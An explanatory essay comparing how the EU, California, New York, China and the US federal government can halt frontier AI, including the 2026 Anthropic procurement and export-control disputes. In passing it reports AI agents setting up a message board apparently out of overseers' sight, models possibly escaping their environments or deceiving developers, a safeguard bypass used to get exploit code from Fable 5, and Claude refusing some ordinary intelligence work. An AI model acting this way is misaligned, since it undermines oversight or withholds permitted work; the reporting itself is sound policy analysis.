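In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both laboratories. According to Constantin, they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests partly concerned whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

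In November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents had happened, what they had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter whose signatories, including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to escalate from information requests, the mildest of the Commission's powers and the one it was still using, to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

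The AI Office may lack the staff to use its other powers quickly. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Christoph also notes that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers over them, but issued no fines in the first year. Evaluating a model requires specialists, and AI developers can pay them far more than the AI Office can.

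cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with the company's highest danger rating for cybersecurity, and the Commission had not publicly tried to stop it. OpenAI would say its safeguards made the release acceptable, and the Commission would need to evaluate the model to show otherwise.

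European regulators have used older privacy law to shut off running AI services. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the same authority issued an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority could act quickly because it already understood the law it was using. The orders applied only in Italy, and because they concerned personal data, they do not show that a regulator can judge a model's more dangerous abilities.

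The EU has a simpler rule for AI products that legislators have already judged unacceptable, which is to ban them. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, and individuals can enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The regulator has to prove what the system does, which is much easier than proving that a general-purpose model might cause a catastrophe.

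### Publication, reporting and audits in American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a very large model and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. SB 53 also requires them to assess risks from models they use only internally, and it is clearer on this point than the AI Act.

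SB 53 does not let anyone stop training, block a release or withdraw a model. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth a trillion dollars. The law also defines critical incidents fairly narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only in some circumstances. The law therefore may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody. California's November lawsuit over the attack relies on older, more general laws.

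California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state credential independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 makes auditors register before they can check a developer's compliance with state law. Auditors may not audit their own earlier work, and people who were responsible for the subject of an audit at the developer in the past 12 months may not work on that audit. But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

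An audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm, which will attract companies that expect to pass. A developer with something to hide can avoid the audit and accept the extra legal risk, so a voluntary system is likely to miss the companies that most need checking. The bill's supporters say auditors are essential because industry can't grade its own homework (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but these laws still allow companies to decline an audit.

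Auditors must register from 2029. On 18 September Newsom issued an order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts to recommend stronger laws. It also includes proposals to place verifiers inside frontier laboratories and to create a "kill switch" that the government could verify, which is similar to an idea Russell put to the US Senate in 2023. Newsom's successor could drop these proposals after he leaves office in January 2027, though he left open the possibility of calling a special session of the legislature before then, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Illinois's SB 315 also covers audits. Auditors can't hold a model back, but their reports can give a board or an attorney general a reason to act.

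New York came closest to prohibiting the deployment of dangerous models. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this rule and brought the law much closer to SB 53. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

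Without the dropped rule on "unreasonable risk", a developer in New York can publish an honest account of a serious danger and still release the model without violating the RAISE Act, provided that its own framework allows the release. Critics of the rule could reasonably object that the term is vague and that a court would struggle to apply it to a new technology, but courts routinely apply similarly vague standards in negligence cases.

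### Registration and suspension in China

China controls release more directly. Rules issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and six other agencies cover companies that offer generative AI to the public there. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Officials can then inspect the service and ask how the company trained the model. They can order the company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a breach of the rules or if the breach is serious.

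This gives officials the right to block a release or withdraw a running service. They rely mostly on evidence about content. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The developer must test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into other computers.

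The 2023 rules also don't apply to a developer that only researches a model or uses it internally. China therefore has roughly the same gap as Europe, and its most direct power begins when the public gets access. Suspending a service has less effect on developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published the weights of many models.

China's new rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. The companies withdrew a popular kind of product because of the coming rules, without a publicised order against either company. The rules deal with features users can see, though, so this is weak evidence of how Chinese regulators would handle a hidden danger in a model.

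The state can also influence a company from inside. Chinese company law requires firms to let Communist Party organisations operate, and the Party's constitution calls for one in any firm with at least three Party members. In state-owned companies, these organisations have a formal role in major decisions. In private companies, they are supposed to guide the firm and make sure it follows the law. This role can give them influence, but it does not give them a legal right to halt a model.

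The Chinese state also holds small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in particular subsidiaries of technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that an entity linked to the internet regulator had taken 1 per cent of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Alibaba develops its Qwen models elsewhere in the group, so a director appointed there would not necessarily see decisions about them. DeepSeek looked more like a founder-controlled firm in early 2025, when Reuters found from corporate records that its controlling shareholder was Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

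Golden shares are probably more useful to Chinese officials for information than for control, because officials can stop a large company without owning any of it. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. A state-appointed director might have told them earlier what the company planned.

The table compares the laws written for AI. It leaves out general remedies, such as the court order California is seeking against OpenAI.

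| | EU (AI Act) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | China (2023 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | No clear power | No | No | No clear power |
| Block a release | Yes, by urgent order or a request backed by fines | No | No | Yes, by refusing registration |
| Withdraw a running system | Yes, by a request backed by fines | No | No | Yes, by suspending the service |
| Who acts | European Commission | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | Internet regulator and other agencies |
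| Evidence needed | Apparent breach and urgent risk for an interim order | Proof of a violation | Proof of a violation | Failed assessment, or a serious or uncorrected breach |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on the underlying law |
| Where to challenge it | Court of Justice | State courts | State courts | Administrative review or a court, in principle |

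A Chinese company can sue a regulator, but it has a strong reason not to if it needs that regulator's approval for its next product.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The US federal government preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes and the Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the federal preference for self-regulation with the laws California Governor Gavin Newsom was signing in the same weeks.

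The promised board committee would be much more independent at some companies than at others. OpenAI already has one under a separate Foundation, while at SpaceX, which owns xAI, the committee's members would depend on Elon Musk for their seats. Unless a company puts the committee's powers in its charter, the promise doesn't give anyone a lasting right to halt anything.

Nobody can sue to enforce the accord itself. If a company falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might still take action, because it can treat false claims to consumers as deception, and investors who had relied on the claim might sue. That gives the promises some legal effect, but only against dishonesty. A company could announce that it was leaving the accord and then dismiss the auditor.

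Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. A federal AI law now looks somewhat more likely, though Trump could veto it.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer and can see its models before release. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI named four organisations for its first phase.

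Such evaluators could see a training run or a risky internal test while it was happening, which is where the statutes are weakest. They might have recognised the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May. But an evaluator under contract to the developer normally cannot stop the work, and the developer can decline to renew the contract. Evaluators would be much more useful if they could take a serious warning to a regulator without the company's permission, and the company had to explain publicly why it had dismissed one.

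When the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. An organisation embedded at OpenAI might therefore be a poor candidate to evaluate OpenAI's models for the EU, even though it would know them best. The Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, one of the four organisations working with OpenAI, as a member of its expert panel. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. It is better for such a meeting to include people who have studied the models closely, even if some have connections to a developer. So few people are qualified that a strict rule against such connections could leave hardly anyone.

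### Legal form under these laws

Under the AI Act, a regulator directs its order to the provider, meaning the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. At OpenAI, the provider is the business rather than the Foundation that controls it, and at Anthropic it is the company rather than the trust. When the Commission wants access to a model, the people authorised by law or by the company's statutes to represent the company must provide it. A trustee who agreed with the regulator could help by replacing directors but could not grant access to the company's systems.

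The choice of entity can also change the size of a fine. *Article 101* refers to the provider's worldwide turnover without specifying whether a parent company's sales count. If only a subsidiary's sales counted, a group could reduce its potential fines by developing models in a company that sells very little. Under EU competition law, the whole group's sales normally count, and the Commission would presumably argue for the same rule here. The question matters for xAI because SpaceX bought it, and most of the group's business has nothing to do with AI.

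California closes that loophole for its revenue threshold by counting affiliates' revenue, but leaves another. A laboratory that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on training but sold nothing would fall below the $500 million threshold and escape the main duties of SB 53, however dangerous its model was. The threshold makes sense as protection for small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do.

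SB 53 also makes some of a developer's voluntary promises enforceable. A developer that promises in its published framework to pause when a model passes some danger level can face a penalty for continuing. This gives company lawyers a reason to remove specific promises before publication, and developers can amend a framework later if they publish the new version and explain the change.

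## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

Besides asking developers for voluntary promises, the US government used two older powers against Anthropic in 2026, pushing it first towards fewer safeguards and then towards more. In March it used procurement law to exclude the company's Claude models from military work because Anthropic would not remove two limits on their use. In June, officials who thought the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models were too weak used export controls, which forced those models offline.

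### The contract and the two refusals

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the department demanded that it accept "all lawful use."

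Officials also had a practical complaint about Claude's reliability. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work but kept the two limits. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation made officials more worried that Claude might fail them when they needed it.

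A model that refuses to work on an ordinary intelligence report has a product defect that better training can fix, but training could not settle the policy disagreement over the two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not back down. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. By 3 March they had designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin lists these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

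The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was the most dangerous of the government's measures for the company. Amazon and Google, its largest cloud suppliers, also sell to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the measures could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). That is at least ten times the value of the contract it had refused to change.

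### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
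| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, the Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that Judge Lin found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". In August, once she had the government's records, she called them "slim". She concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no real basis for expecting sabotage, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation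 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The appeals court deferred more to the military from the start. In April it called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, and was reluctant to have judges manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated for Anthropic's public statements, because they thought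 it had acted over the contract terms.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Her reading seems to fit a supply chain law better, since a buyer can plan around a limit the seller has announced but not around hidden tampering. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" and that a commander whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

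The majority's reading is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all safety training would count as manipulating a product under that reading. The Pentagon would still have to show a national security risk, and the statute governs only procurement. But a future defence secretary could use the statute to press any supplier to remove a safeguard.

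Both main rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in the department's work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

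### Who should decide how the military uses AI

According to Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters elect the president and Congress, which writes the laws on surveillance and war, but they don't elect Anthropic's directors. If a few companies supply all the best models and each sets its own conditions, their boards could end up making defence policy that voters can't change.

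Anthropic gives different reasons for its two limits. It says today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. This is a claim about its own product, which it knows better than any customer, and manufacturers routinely refuse to approve uses they consider unsafe. It also says mass surveillance using AI could threaten Americans' privacy even where the surveillance is legal. That is a political judgement, so the Pentagon's argument is stronger against this limit. However, the limit would protect citizens from their own government, and officials are poorly placed to decide alone how much protection citizens need.

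The democratic argument also supports some of the government's measures much better than others. Anthropic did not stop the military from building an autonomous weapon with another company's model, so the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, as an elected government is plainly entitled to do. That doesn't mean the government may forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on civilian work, which punishes the company for refusing and warns others not to refuse. If every capable supplier refused, the Pentagon would have a stronger case for compelling them, but Congress could then debate the terms and write them into law.

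### How the government took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic then switched both off for everybody because it saw no other way to comply.

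1. *Amazon finds a way around the safeguards.* Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

2. *Officials ask Anthropic to act.* David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets his account beside the company's, which is that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws.

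3. *The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement.* A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

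4. *Anthropic disables both models.* The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

5. *Anthropic changes the safeguards.* It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

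6. *The Commerce Department lifts the controls in two stages.* On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic did not, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order on two models therefore also gave officials influence over later ones.

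It is still unclear whether the danger justified the order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such abilities, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The claim is specific enough for other researchers to check, but Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back.

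Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for assessment, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and that the rules did not require them to.

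### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The government has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

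The letter's legal basis looks doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a person who queries Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

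The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. However, the bureau does not treat sharing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. Rozenshtein finds the order more plausible as a control on weights, or on particular answers that would help an attacker, than as a ban on all foreign use. He notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

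This power to halt AI systems is fast and broad. The commerce secretary holds it, only the president can dismiss him, and no member of the public can make him use it. Its use took a running system out of service within hours, without a hearing or a published finding. It could also restrict work inside a laboratory, because foreign researchers need a licence to work with a controlled model's weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

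A power with so few conditions also makes it easy for the government to favour some developers over others. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Anthropic was not the only target, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request.

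Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler instead pointed to a voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June, under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. His comment suggests the framework is less than fully voluntary, but developers still have no standard to meet.

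### What Anthropic's legal form changed

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms with little fear of a stockholder lawsuit. An ordinary company's board could probably have refused too, by arguing that a malfunctioning weapon would ruin the company's reputation. That argument gets harder as the cost of refusing rises from $200 million to billions. Anthropic's directors could also point to the mission in their charter.

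Anthropic's leaders kept the two limits because they wanted to. Delaware's balancing rule would also have let them drop the limits, and no outsider could have sued to make them keep either one.

The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board deserves little credit for the refusal. Its appointees were a minority of the board when Trump and Hegseth acted, and news reports attribute the decision to Amodei. The trust's appointees were a majority by the time the June letter arrived, but neither of Anthropic's statements about the suspension mentions the trust. In any case, directors elected by the trust would have had no more right than other directors to ignore the licence requirement.

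The trust and the charter could not protect Anthropic from the US government, because procurement law and export controls apply regardless of a supplier's legal form. If Anthropic had written the two limits into its charter, later directors would have found it harder to abandon them under pressure, but the Pentagon could still have excluded the company for enforcing them.
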